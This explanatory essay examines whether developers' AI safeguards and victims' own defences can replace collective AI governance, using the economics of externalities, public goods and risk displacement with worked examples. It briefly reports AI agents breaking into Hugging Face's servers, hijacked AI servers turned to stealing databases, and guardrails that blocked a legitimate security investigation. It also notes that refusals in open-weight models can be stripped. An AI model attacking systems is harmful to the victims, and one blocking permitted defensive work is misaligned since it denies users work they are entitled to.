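# Can individual AI safety mitigations substitute for collective governance?

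## Individual and collective measures against a shared risk

Artificial intelligence systems can harm people who neither built them nor use them. A criminal can use a chatbot to write code for breaking into a hospital's computers, and a system can pursue a goal its developer never intended. An individual mitigation is a protective measure that one party chooses to adopt and pays for itself, such as a company training its model to refuse certain requests or a bank buying better intrusion detection. A collective measure is a rule, agreement, institution or jointly funded good that binds or protects many parties at once, such as a statute, a treaty or a public body that tests models. Individual measures can be adopted faster. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, that the best AI systems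 improve from month to month while major legislation typically takes years. If individual measures could replace collective ones, nobody would need to wait for that legislation.

In 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and warned that the model's skill in cybersecurity could cause serious damage in the wrong hands. According to CyberScoop, a news site on computer security, the company therefore routes queries on a few topics, including cybersecurity and biology, to an older and weaker model. A safeguard is a measure like this one, which a developer applies to its own model or to access to it.

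Other developers release their models differently. In June Z.ai, a Beijing company, published GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of a Claude model from February. AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, put GLM-5.2 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. By August Z.ai had a successor, GLM-5.3, trained specifically to find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported scores on which GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at finding known flaws but trailed it at turning flaws into working attacks.

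Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai screened risky requests and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the company held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. But anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless" (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

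Anthropic's Fable 5 withholds help with an attack, but a rival's model, GLM-5.3, gives that help once someone has altered it. Fable 5's refusal reduces Anthropic's risk, because fewer attacks will run through its accounts and fewer lawsuits and investigations will follow. It reduces a hospital's risk only from attackers who would have used Fable 5 and cannot do as well with something else. The hospital is about as exposed as before to attackers for whom GLM-5.3 is good enough.

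### Costs and benefits that fall on other people

Anthropic's own accounts leave out what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that one party's action creates for others who neither pay nor are paid for it. A household that burns damp wood, for example, saves on heating while the neighbours breathe the smoke. A firm that leaves its AI server open to the internet can also harm others. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that looks for such servers and instructs the model it finds there to scan for new targets and steal their databases. The firm pays for the computing power, but the other losses fall on the organisations whose databases are stolen, and the firm had no financial reason to consider them when it decided how carefully to secure its server.

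Externalities can also be benefits. The extreme case is a public good, which benefits everyone once it exists, including those who did not pay for it. *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods* (Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt, 2010) gives lighthouses, dams and national defence as examples. Published safety research is also a public good. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering a model's training data kept the model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. Once researchers publish such a method, any developer can apply it, including one that spent nothing on the research.

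A party that bears only part of the harm it causes has little reason to prevent the rest. Bengio and colleagues argue that this applies to AI companies, because many potential harms fall on third parties, and companies have less incentive to invest in preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Competition weakens this incentive further, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Bengio and colleagues say only that firms may underinvest. They also note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence so far on how well these work in the long run.

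### Lowering the chance of a loss and lowering its size

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) gave economics its standard terms for what a party can do about its own risk. Self-protection is spending that lowers the probability of one's own loss, and self-insurance is spending that lowers the size of that loss. Lohse and colleagues give the example of a homeowner who installs an alarm, which makes a burglary less likely, and buys a safe, which leaves the burglar less to take. A hospital facing AI-assisted intruders self-protects by patching software flaws before the intruders find them, and self-insures by keeping offline copies of its patient records. Some measures do some of both, such as network monitoring that catches an intruder early.

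Neither term settles who gets the benefit. The costs and benefits of the alarm and the safe stay in one house, whereas a dam lowers the probability of a flood for a whole valley. Lohse and colleagues work out what follows from that difference. Take *n* identical people, each of whom suffers a loss *L* with probability *p*, and let *C* be what they spend together on a shared protective good. Let *b* be the value, in money, that one person gets from one more unit of *C*. If the good lowers the probability of the loss, then

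*b* = −*p*′(*C*) × (*U*₁ − *U*₂) / *EU*′

Here −*p*′(*C*) is the fall in probability that the extra unit buys, *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the person's utility without and with the loss, and *EU*′, the expected utility of one more unit of income, converts the result into money. If the good shrinks the loss instead, then

*b* = −*L*′(*C*) × *p* × *U*₂′ / *EU*′

which is the reduction in the loss, weighted by the chance of needing it and by how much money matters to somebody who has just been hit.

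The group should spend until *n* × *b* = 1, where the last unit costs 1 and returns a total of 1 to the group. A person who decides alone, taking the others' contributions as given, stops where *b* = 1 because they ignore the benefit to the other *n* − 1 people. If there are 1,000 people and *b* is 0.05, the next euro of spending would return 50 euros to the group but only five cents to whoever pays it, so nobody pays it, even though everyone is careful and well informed.

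The same formula also provides the best argument for leaving some protection to individuals. When a measure benefits only the party that buys it, *n* is 1, the two conditions are the same, and a private decision is as good as a collective one. Whether an AI safeguard can be left to individuals therefore depends largely on whether it protects only its buyer, like the safe, or many people at once, like the dam.

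Many measures are partly individual and partly collective. Lohse and colleagues assume that one person's loss does not affect another's chance of loss. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) drop that assumption and study interdependent security, where parties can protect themselves but still catch harm from a neighbour. Here too, parties that cannot coordinate spend too little on protection, because each one's spending partly benefits the rest. Their remedy, insurance contracts with deductibles that leave part of the loss with the insured party, corrects some of the shortfall.

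### Developers, exposed parties and single states

Individual mitigations can come from three kinds of actor: developers, organisations exposed to the risk, and people exposed to it. The developer whose system creates the risk can act at the source, and a single change to its model reaches every user of that model. But the developer bears only a fraction of the harm, which weakens its motive to prevent it. An exposed organisation or person, such as a hospital, has a strong motive to prevent harm to itself but controls only its own actions.

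The third kind of actor is the single state. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies Ehrlich and Becker's terms to whole countries, using the example of an island that floods every second year without dikes, every sixth year with six-foot dikes, and every eleventh year with fifteen-foot dikes. Building dikes is self-protection, and stockpiling food in the dry years is self-insurance.

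Some of what a state does for its own security also protects its neighbours, even when the state decides on it alone. In Ihori and McGuire's two-country model, if one country supplies all the protection and all the insurance, the other is always better off than in isolation, but the supplier cannot be. If one country supplies the protection and the other supplies the insurance, both are better off than in isolation.

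A state's own AI rules can therefore be a collective or an individual measure, depending on whether the parties considered are companies or states. A national law that requires developers to test their models for cyber capabilities is a collective measure for the companies it covers, but among states it is a unilateral choice, with the usual weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues point out that harm may occur outside the country where a system was built, that firms may relocate to avoid stricter rules, and that governments may hesitate to slow their own industry if they believe others are not doing the same.

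### What "substitute" can mean

Whether an individual measure can substitute for a collective one depends on at least three questions: whether it lowers the adopter's own risk, whether it lowers total risk (the expected harm summed over everybody), and whether it does so at no greater cost than a collective measure would. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others.

A burglar alarm can lower the owner's risk but leave the town's unchanged if the burglar goes next door instead. Economists call a risk transferable when protecting one party shifts it to others, and filterable when protecting one party also reduces it for others. Some measures mainly benefit others. For example, a company that has already patched a flaw in widely used software gains almost no safety by reporting it to the maker, but the report can make every other user safer.

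Safeguards on AI models can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. CBS News reported that Hugging Face tried to investigate using advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but their guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The company turned to open-weight models instead. This one incident doesn't show whether such guardrails raise or lower total risk, since the attackers they stop seldom make the news. It does mean that a developer's own risk is a poor proxy for everyone's, because a safeguard that lowers the developer's exposure to misuse got in the way of a victim.

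A measure that lowers both the owner's risk and the total risk can still be the wrong choice if another measure achieves the same for less money. Suppose a thousand houses stand on a flood plain, and each owner can build a wall for 2,000 euros that works perfectly. The walls would cost two million euros in total, so a dam that protects the houses equally well for half a million would be the better choice. If only ten houses stood there, the walls would cost 20,000 euros in total and would be a better choice than the dam.

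Collective measures have drawbacks besides the expense of building them. Bengio and colleagues note that international coordination constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments, and can require long negotiations among countries with different priorities. A fair comparison with individual measures has to count these drawbacks and the harm that occurs during the negotiations.

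Adding up each party's risk separately can also miss systemic risk, which arises from connections and shared dependencies among parties. When many organisations rely on the same few AI models, a single fault can reach all of them at once, even if each has taken sensible precautions for itself.

### Substitutes at the margin and full replacement

In economics, "substitute" has a weaker meaning than in ordinary speech. Two measures are substitutes if more of one makes an additional unit of the other less valuable, and complements if it makes that unit more valuable. Ehrlich and Becker compared market insurance with self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, and self-protection, which reduces its probability. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, summarises their finding that market insurance and self-insurance are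 substitutes, while market insurance and self-protection could, surprisingly, be complements. For example, a safe is a form of self-insurance that leaves less to insure. A burglar alarm is a form of self-protection that makes burglary less likely, so the insurer can charge a lower premium and the policy becomes a better buy.

However, the insurer will reward the owner for the alarm only if it can observe it. Otherwise, the owner has less reason to install one, because the insurer now covers the losses. This is moral hazard, which Ehrlich and Becker, as quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, say arises because insurance would "narrow the differences between incomes in different states". Likewise, in the formula for *b*, the value of lowering the probability goes to zero as *U*₁ and *U*₂ converge.

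Ihori and McGuire find that one of a government's own protective measures can crowd out another. In their example, an island needs a stockpile of 100 tonnes for the flood year. Without dikes, there is only one dry year between floods, so the island must set aside all 100 tonnes in that year. With six-foot dikes it sets aside 20 tonnes in each of five dry years, and with fifteen-foot dikes 10 tonnes in each of ten. Dikes therefore make the stockpile easier to build up. But if the island can insure itself at a fair price, and whoever decides on the dikes ignores this saving, it builds no dikes. Whether two measures support each other or crowd each other out can depend on whether the person deciding on one considers how it affects the other.

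One measure can substitute for another, in the sense of reducing spending on it, without being able to replace it entirely. If every house in a town installs sprinklers, the tenth fire engine becomes less useful and the town may sell it, but that does not mean the town can close the fire station. Lohse and colleagues find that the availability of market insurance reduces spending on shared protection, so the two are substitutes in this sense. Their model also assumes that the first unit of shared protection is enormously valuable, so that spending on it never falls to zero. This assumption keeps the mathematics simple, and it means that their result cannot be evidence for or against full replacement.

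In other models, individual measures can fully replace market insurance. Isaac Ehrlich and Yong Yin (2012), quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*, argue that self-insurance and self-protection, "when sufficiently effective", make it more likely that people buy no market insurance at all, which economists call a corner solution. The condition about effectiveness matters because a measure can reduce how much insurance people buy long before it is effective enough to make them buy none.

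For AI, it is fairly easy to support the claim that individual measures reduce the benefit of an additional collective rule. If hospitals halve their losses from AI-assisted break-ins, one more rule for developers prevents less harm than before. The hospitals' defences can replace such rules altogether only if, with those defences in place, even the most beneficial rule would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

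## What defending each victim costs compared with reducing the hazard at its source

A hospital deciding how much to spend against intruders compares that spending with its own expected loss, which is the chance of a break-in multiplied by what the break-in would cost. Call the spending *x* and the expected loss that remains *ℓ*(*x*). The hospital wants *x* + *ℓ*(*x*) to be as small as possible, so it keeps spending as long as another euro takes more than a euro off the expected loss, and stops where

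−*ℓ*′(*x*) = 1

Spending at the source, for example on safeguards at the developers whose models the intruders use, lowers the expected losses of many organisations at once. If *S* is that spending and *ℓ*ᵢ(*S*) is what organisation *i* still expects to lose, the total cost to everyone is lowest where the last euro saves one euro across all *n* of them:

−*ℓ*₁′(*S*) − *ℓ*₂′(*S*) − … − *ℓ*ₙ′(*S*) = 1

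This is the earlier *n* × *b* = 1 rule, expressed in money and extended to victims who may differ from one another. As before, a victim deciding alone counts only its own term in the sum.

### A hundred firms

Suppose 100 firms each expect to lose €10,000 to AI-assisted break-ins over the next five years. Each firm can buy its own defence for a one-off €3,000, which cuts its expected loss by 80%, to €2,000. Alternatively, all the developers whose models the attackers could use can adopt a safeguard that costs €150,000 in total and cuts every firm's expected loss by 80%.

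If every firm defends itself, the defences cost 300 and the remaining losses are 200, for a total of 500. The safeguard costs 150 and leaves the same 200, for a total of 350. The remaining losses are the same either way, so the choice is between paying 3 per firm and paying a flat 150, and these costs are equal at 50 firms.

| Number of firms | Total cost if each firm defends itself | Total cost with the safeguard at the source |
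|---|---|---|
| 30 | 150 | 210 |
| 50 | 250 | 250 |
| 90 | 450 | 330 |
| 100 | 500 | 350 |

None of the 100 firms would buy the safeguard alone, since it would pay 150 to save 8. Splitting the bill equally would cost each firm 1.5, half the price of its own defence. But a firm does even better if the other 99 pay and it doesn't, because the safeguard protects it anyway. Even a very large victim might not buy the safeguard. A firm that expected to lose 200 would save 160 from it, more than the 150 it costs. But if that firm could get the same protection from a private defence costing 3, or even 50, it would buy that instead, and the other firms would get no protection from its purchase.

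The order of spending also matters, because once firms have bought their own defences, a cheaper collective safeguard can stop being worth adopting. Suppose 90 firms have all bought defences and each has only 2 left to lose. The safeguard would now save 1.6 per firm, or 144 in total, but it would cost 150. At the start, it was 120 cheaper than the private defences. If there were ten more firms that had bought nothing, the safeguard would save them another 80, and it would be worth adopting again.

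It also matters that the firms can't get their money back. If the defence were a subscription, they could cancel it once the safeguard was in place, because it would then cost each firm 3 and save it only 1.6. Much security spending is recurring (salaries, licences, monitoring contracts), so the sunk-cost problem applies mainly to equipment and one-off redesigns.

The comparison also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the safeguard removes 80% of whatever the private defences miss, which overstates its effect if both stop the same unskilled attackers. The second is that a firm's defence removes its risk without passing it to anyone else, but Jason Shogren and Thomas Crocker have modelled protection that does pass risk to others.

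### When victims should protect themselves

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that reducing a hazard at its source also causes harm, so the two harms should be compared. His standard example is a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Most economists had concluded that the factory's owner should be liable for the damage, but Coase replied that the problem is reciprocal: "To avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A." Stopping the smoke would help the neighbours at the factory's expense. AI safeguards likewise burden legitimate users, as Hugging Face found when guardrails blocked its investigation of the July break-in.

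If bargaining were free, the 100 firms would pay the developers 150 for the safeguard and keep the difference. But bargaining involves transaction costs, which include finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* presents Coase's article as an argument for comparing arrangements where such costs are widespread. In the example, the safeguard saves 1.5 per firm compared with private defence. If signing up each firm costs more than that, the firms should defend themselves.

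Lawyers and economists use the term "least-cost avoider" for the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. The developers are the least-cost avoiders if there are 100 firms, but the firms are if there are only 30. However, the least-cost avoider doesn't always have a reason to act. The firm in the earlier example that left its AI server open to the internet could close it for almost nothing, but it has little reason of its own to do so.

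Private defence has a clear advantage against local harms. Householders, for example, can use vents and isolation panels to keep out radon, a natural gas that seeps into some houses from the ground. In *Valuing Risk in Experimental Markets*, Shogren (1988) argues that where people can protect themselves efficiently, a public agency may do better to inform them than to provide the protection itself. He contrasts such cases with the Chernobyl nuclear accident, where people could take iodine tablets but do little else at a reasonable price. Many AI risks are also partly local. A hospital knows which of its staff can open patient records through a chatbot, and a developer or regulator usually doesn't.

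Victims may also differ in exposure. Keep the total expected loss of the 100 firms at 1,000, but suppose that 20 of them expect to lose 46 each and the other 80 only 1 each. If the defence still costs each buyer 3 and removes 80% of its loss, only the 20 exposed firms will buy it. They pay 60 in total and still expect to lose 184, while the other 80 firms expect to lose 80 in total. The sum is 324, compared with 350 for the safeguard. Private defence is cheaper for these 100 firms because those with little to lose don't buy it.

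Finally, a collective measure may cost more or work less well than its planners expected. In the original example, private defence becomes cheaper if the safeguard costs more than 300 rather than 150, or if it removes less than 65% of the loss rather than 80%. Delay also adds to the losses. The 100 firms lose an average of 200 a year when unprotected, so if they simply waited through two years of negotiation over the safeguard, they would lose 400, which is more than the 300 it would cost to defend all of them at once.

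These are good reasons to use private defence only when the victims are few, the harm is local or concentrated, or the collective measure is slow or poor. When a hazard reaches thousands of organisations through a handful of developers, the victims are many and the harm is widespread, though the collective measure may still be slow or poor.

### What defensive spending reveals about the harm

To make this comparison for a real hazard, someone has to estimate how much harm it does. Victims' spending on defence doesn't measure that harm by itself. A firm wouldn't pay 3 for protection it valued at less, so its spending is only a minimum for what the protection is worth to it. In the 100-firm example, the firms spend 300 on defence and still lose 200, so the hazard costs them 500 in total, and they would have lost 1,000 with no defences.

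Courant and Porter (1981), in *Averting Expenditure and the Cost of Pollution*, examined this problem for dirty air. In their model, people buy soap to stay clean, and both soap and clean air contribute to cleanliness. What a person would pay for slightly cleaner air is

willingness to pay = *C*ₐ / *C*ₛ

where *C*ₐ is the extra cleanliness from a unit of cleaner air and *C*ₛ is the extra cleanliness from one more dollar of soap. The ratio is the amount of soap money that would give the same result as the cleaner air. One might expect people to cut their spending on soap by that amount when the air improves, but in general they don't.

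Suppose cleanliness costs 5 a unit and a household buys 10 units, spending 50. The air improves and the price falls to 4. The household could save 10 by still buying 10 units, but because cleanliness is cheaper, it buys 12 and spends 48. The improvement is worth between 10 and 12 to the household, although its spending falls by only 2. If it had bought 13 units, its spending would have risen to 52, and an observer who looked only at spending would have concluded that the cleaner air did harm.

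Extra spending on protection can also overstate what pollution costs people. Courant and Porter point out that as water gets dirtier, people may install much more elaborate purification systems and end up with cleaner water than before, so part of the extra spending buys a higher standard. They say it is hard to tell how often this happens. If people also dislike dirty air for its own sake, as most do, even complete knowledge of how soap works is not enough to tell whether spending overstates or understates the cost of pollution.

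The same reasoning applies to computer security. If developers' safeguards make attackers less capable, a hospital may spend more on its defences, because each euro now buys more protection. Changes in security budgets are therefore weak evidence of whether AI has made attacks worse or whether safeguards work.

Ignoring defensive spending is also a mistake. Deschenes, Greenstone and Shapiro (2017) measured how much of this spending a reduction at the source can save in *Defensive Investments and the Demand for Air Quality*. They studied a US programme that capped emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, a gas that damages the lungs. The cap covered more than 2,500 power-generating units and industrial boilers in eastern and midwestern states from 2003 to 2008. The programme was collective, but each owner could choose between cutting emissions and buying permits from other owners.

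In a working paper of the same name, Deschenes, Greenstone and Shapiro (2012) set out the accounting. A person's willingness to pay for a small reduction in pollution is

*w* = *p*_w × d*s*/d*c* + *p*ₐ × ∂*a*/∂*c* − (∂*u*/∂*s*)/*λ* × d*s*/d*c*

Here *c* is the pollution, *s* the days of illness and *a* the amount of defence, such as medicine. The first term is lost work time, valued at the wage *p*_w. The second is the extra defence that pollution makes people buy, at its price *p*ₐ. The third is the unpleasantness of being ill, including the risk of death, which *λ* converts into money. Most earlier research had left out the second term. If people defend themselves well, pollution may make few of them ill, so a study that counts only illness will find little harm even though people are spending heavily to avoid getting ill.

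The cap applied only from May to September, which allowed a three-way comparison: summer against winter, before against after the programme started, and participating against non-participating states. A national rise in drug prices should not look like an effect of the cap, because it would affect both groups of states. Neither should a change in one state's health insurance, which would normally affect winter as well as summer. The 2012 version's data on medicines came from the insurance records of 16 large employers and covered over 100 million purchases. As a check, Deschenes and colleagues looked at medicines for stomach and bowel conditions, which air pollution should not affect, and found little change.

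emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports in its summary *Accounting for defensive investments in demand for air quality* that emissions were nearly 40% lower in 2005–2007, with almost all of the reduction in the summer months. Spending on medicines fell by about 1.6%. In the published article, Deschenes and colleagues value this saving at about $800 million a year and the reduction in deaths at about $1.3 billion. Lower spending on medicines therefore made up over a third of the total benefit.

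The 2012 version also estimates that the programme's reductions cost at most $759 million a year, because permits cost $2,080 per ton on average and an owner would not pay more than that to avoid emitting a ton. The later figure for medicines alone is roughly equal to this upper limit on the cost of the whole programme.

The setting favoured action at the source. About 700 coal-fired generating units produced 95% of the nitrogen oxides in the market, and by the 2012 estimate the programme reduced ozone exposure for more than 135 million people. Wind carried the pollution from the Midwest to the Northeast, so neither a household nor a single north-eastern state could stop it. The programme's benefits easily exceeded its costs, even though litigation delayed it in the Midwest until May 2004 and Deschenes and colleagues found only mixed evidence that levels of fine particles fell. The US Environmental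 Protection Agency had expected about half of the health benefits to come from lower levels of those particles.

The medicine figures come from insurance records that leave out the uninsured and the elderly. Insurers paid most of the price, so patients may have valued the drugs at less than they cost. On the other hand, the estimate excludes the cost of other defences, such as staying indoors. Deschenes and colleagues also didn't test whether more medicine could have produced the same health at a lower price. But people could already buy medicine before the programme began, and the fall in deaths shows that their private defences had not prevented a good deal of harm.

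Michael Greenstone, one of the three economists, said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *How much is clean air worth?* (2017) that counting burglaries is not enough to measure the cost of crime, because people also pay for alarm systems. A count of successful AI-assisted attacks likewise leaves out spending on defense. It can stay flat while every hospital and bank spends more each year to prevent them.

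### Paying for private and collective protection in experiments

Private defence may be popular even where collective protection would be cheaper. In experiments in the late 1980s, Shogren tested what students at Appalachian State University would pay for each. Each student in a group of six started a round with $10 and faced a lottery, for example a 20% chance of losing $4 and an 80% chance of gaining $1. Removing the chance of loss raised the expected payoff by $1.

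In the private version, students submitted sealed bids for full protection. The highest bidder got it and paid the second-highest bid, so students had no reason to bid less than the protection was worth to them. In the collective version, Shogren added up the six bids. If the total covered a cost that the students didn't know ($6 for the 20% lottery), he announced a price based on the average bid, and the group got protection only if all six accepted. The students could not talk to each other. Each lottery had one hypothetical round, then ten rounds with real money, then another hypothetical round.

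*The Impact of Self-Protection and Self-Insurance on Individual Response to Risk* (Shogren, 1990) reports that students valued private self-protection most and collective self-insurance least, although the results were less robust when the chance of loss was low. With a 20% chance of loss, the average real-money bid was $2.93 for private self-protection and $1.27 for collective self-protection. With a 40% chance, the averages were $3.93 and $2.13.

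Part of the gap between the private and collective bids probably comes from the auction rules, so the gap alone doesn't show that people simply prefer to protect themselves. Only one student in six could win the private auction, which may have pushed bids up. In the collective auction, a student could bid low and hope that the other five would cover the cost. People are also tempted to let others pay for real collective measures, so the gap is still relevant outside the laboratory.

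In another set of experiments, Shogren offered both kinds of protection in the same round. When the private auction came first, private bids were significantly higher than collective bids in every comparison. For self-protection against the 20% lottery, for example, private bids averaged $1.84 and collective bids averaged $1.34. When the collective auction came first, the difference was significant in only one of eight comparisons. Shogren warns that this order biased private bids downward, because a group that had bought collective protection no longer needed private protection.

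The student who bid highest for private protection could also veto the collective purchase, and did so in nearly 91% of cases. When the private auction came first, that student was already protected and would only have paid twice. The 90 firms that have bought their own defences are in a similar position, except that in the experiment one protected student could block protection for five others who had none.

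The veto may not always have been wasteful. Shogren set the cost at $6, equal to the average benefit for six unprotected people. Once one of them was safe, the other five would gain only $5 on average from a $6 purchase. The purchase looks slightly better when judged by what students were willing to pay, since five bids of $1.34 total $6.70. The unanimity rule is a clearer problem because it let one person decide for everyone. Few real institutions require unanimity, though some international bodies do. Later group experiments have also had participants choose between individual and collective solutions.

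### How the same rules can lead to different outcomes

In practice, developers and victims respond to each other's precautions, although the discussion so far has let only the victims choose theirs. Heyes (2001), in *A Note on Defensive Expenditures*, models an environmental hazard against which both polluters and victims can take precautions. Polluters owe damages even if they weren't careless (strict liability), but the authorities enforce this only some of the time. Heyes finds that there can be several equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Two economies with identical laws can therefore end up with very different levels of precaution, and he suggests that cultural factors may influence which equilibrium each reaches.

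The example of the 100 firms illustrates this, although the numbers are not from Heyes. Suppose the developers act together and must compensate the firms for half of all losses. If no firm defends itself, the developers expect to pay 500 in damages. A safeguard costing 150 would cut that to 100, so they adopt it. Each firm then expects to lose 2 and recover half. A private defence would save a firm 0.8 but cost 3, so no firm buys one. Neither the developers nor the firms have a reason to change their decisions, and the total cost is 350, made up of 150 for the safeguard and 200 in losses.

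Suppose instead that all the firms have defended themselves. Their losses fall to 200, and the developers expect to pay only 100 in damages. The safeguard would cost the developers 150 and save them only 80, so they don't adopt it. Without the safeguard, a firm that dropped its defence would save 3, but its expected losses would rise by 8 and it would recover only half of that. It would lose 4 to save 3, so it keeps the defence. The total cost is 500, and again nobody has a reason to change.

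Both outcomes are stable when the developers pay for between 19% and 62% of the losses. If they pay less, they never adopt the safeguard. If they pay more, the firms get so much compensation that defending themselves isn't worth the money, and the developers adopt the safeguard.

Heyes also examines subsidies for self-defence. In the 100-firm example, a subsidy can raise the total cost from 350 to 500. In the cheaper outcome, the developers have a safeguard and the firms have no defences. If a government then pays 2.5 of the 3 that a defence costs, each firm pays 0.5 to save 0.8, so all of them buy one. Once the firms are defended, the safeguard saves the developers too little in damages to justify its cost, and they leave it off their next models.

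## Protection that removes a risk and protection that moves it to others

In the example of the 100 firms, each firm's defence lowered its own losses and left the other firms' losses unchanged. But real attackers who fail at one firm may try the next. This is called displacement, in which an attacker or hazard moves from a protected target or tool to a less protected one. If attackers take from the other firms whatever each defence saves its buyer, the group spends €300,000 on defence and still loses €1 million, as much as it would have lost with no defences.

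### The sign of the spillover

Suppose two parties face the same hazard, and party 1 spends *x* on protection. The expected loss of party 1 is *ℓ*₁ and that of party 2 is *ℓ*₂, and *x* can affect both. Like the hospital earlier, party 1 acting alone stops where the last euro saves it one euro:

−∂*ℓ*₁/∂*x* = 1

For the two of them together, the best stopping point also counts what happens to party 2:

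−∂*ℓ*₁/∂*x* − ∂*ℓ*₂/∂*x* = 1

The conditions differ by ∂*ℓ*₂/∂*x*, the change in party 2's loss when party 1 spends another euro. If this term is positive, the risk is transferable, and party 1 spends too much because it ignores the harm it passes on. If it is negative, the risk is filterable, and party 1 spends too little because it ignores the benefit to party 2. Shogren and Crocker (1991) derived both results for environmental hazards in *Cooperative and noncooperative protection against transferable and filterable externalities*.

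As an example of a transferable risk, suppose a thief will rob one of two warehouses, taking goods worth 100. If neither has an alarm, the thief picks at random and each owner expects to lose 50. A visible alarm costs 20, and the thief always prefers a warehouse without one. Buying an alarm lowers an owner's expected loss from 50 to 0 if the other owner has none, and from 100 to 50 if the other owner has one. Either way, the alarm saves its buyer 50, which is more than it costs, so both owners buy one. The thief then picks at random again, so the owners have spent a total of 40 without reducing their expected losses from theft.

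Contagious disease is a filterable risk. Suppose quarantining new animals costs each of two neighbouring cattle farms 20, and saves that farm 15 and its neighbour another 15. Neither farm would do it alone, although each would be 10 better off if both did. Shogren and Crocker recommended coordination for both kinds of risk, but the warehouse owners would agree to buy less protection, while the farmers would agree to buy more.

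Protection can also move a hazard when there is no attacker. *Economic evaluation of sea-level rise adaptation strongly influenced by hydrodynamic feedbacks* (2021) modelled seawalls around San Francisco Bay and found that protecting one stretch of shore can raise the water along others. For example, Stanford News (2021) reports that a wall along the San Jose shoreline would add $723 million to flood damage elsewhere in the bay after a single high tide. Later modelling suggests a smaller effect. According to Knee Deep Times' *New study teases out seawall impacts* (2026), hardening the shore would raise water levels by up to four inches for every five feet of sea-level rise, which is unlikely to increase damage. Restored wetlands, by contrast, can lower high water by up to 20 centimetres in some areas, according to the US Geological Survey.

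### Why a powerful first mover makes overprotection worse

Shogren and Crocker also found that overprotection gets worse if the more powerful party can move first. A small example, with numbers that are not theirs, shows how this can happen. A large bank and a small bank together expect to lose 100 to fraud, and their defences only determine who loses it. If the large bank spends *x* and the small bank spends *y*, the small bank bears this share of the loss:

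1.5*x* / (1.5*x* + *y*)

Each euro the large bank spends therefore has the same effect as €1.50 spent by the small bank. If they decide at the same time, each spends 24. If the large bank commits first, it spends 37.5, because it can foresee that the small bank will then gain less from competing and cut its spending to 18.75. Total spending rises from 48 to about 56, while total fraud stays at 100. The large bank is 1.5 better off and the small bank almost 10 worse off.

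The outcome also depends on which bank commits first. If the small bank does, it spends about 17, the large bank responds with about 22, and both have lower total costs than when they decide simultaneously.

Shogren and Crocker find that when damage responds strongly to a hazard, uncertainty about how much of the hazard can be passed on to others makes overprotection worse. When damage responds weakly, reducing that uncertainty makes overprotection worse.

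### A tracker that thieves cannot see

Two studies of Lojack, an anti-theft device, found opposite effects on car owners who didn't have it. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police activate the transmitter remotely and follow its signal. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), says that police recovered 95% of stolen cars with Lojack, compared with roughly 60% overall. The average loss per theft was about $1,000 with the device and $4,000 without it.

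An owner with Lojack gets a stolen car back but is no less likely to have it stolen, since a thief can't tell which cars have the device. From the buyer's point of view, any fall in thefts is therefore an externality. To measure this effect, Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, examined how Lojack's presence in a market related to theft rates. Lojack had entered US markets one after another, starting with Massachusetts in 1986 and reaching 12 markets by the end of 1994.

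After Lojack was introduced, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These are before-and-after comparisons within each city, so other causes may account for part of the fall. But rates of other crimes didn't change appreciably, which is evidence against a general drop in crime.

Very few cars had the device. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame put the share at 2% after five years in a market, and explain why so few could matter. A chop shop is a workshop that breaks up stolen cars for parts. If 3% of cars have trackers and the shop takes in 50 cars a year, the chance that at least one leads the police there is

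1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

With 100 cars a year, the chance rises to 95%. NBER reports that in Los Angeles alone, Lojack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops, and the arrest rate for thefts of cars with Lojack was three times the rate for other car thefts.

Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three Lojacks in a central city prevented one car theft a year. In high-crime areas, each additional device benefited society by up to 15 times its cost, but the buyer received less than 10% of that benefit. Owners with theft insurance gain even less, because the insurer bears most of the loss. Some insurers offered discounts for Lojack, but these were far too small to raise sales to the level that would be best for society.

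### A tracker that thieves know about

In Mexico, Ford had exclusive use of Lojack for several years and installed it free in selected new models sold in four states. Its dealers ran publicity campaigns that told buyers, and therefore thieves, which models had the device. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied the effect on thefts using insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004. He compared each group of cars with its own earlier theft risk, allowing for trends in each state. He couldn't use the other states as a comparison group because thieves might have moved there.

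| Cars | Thefts a year before the programme | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Lojack models, covered states | 247 | −48% (119 fewer) |
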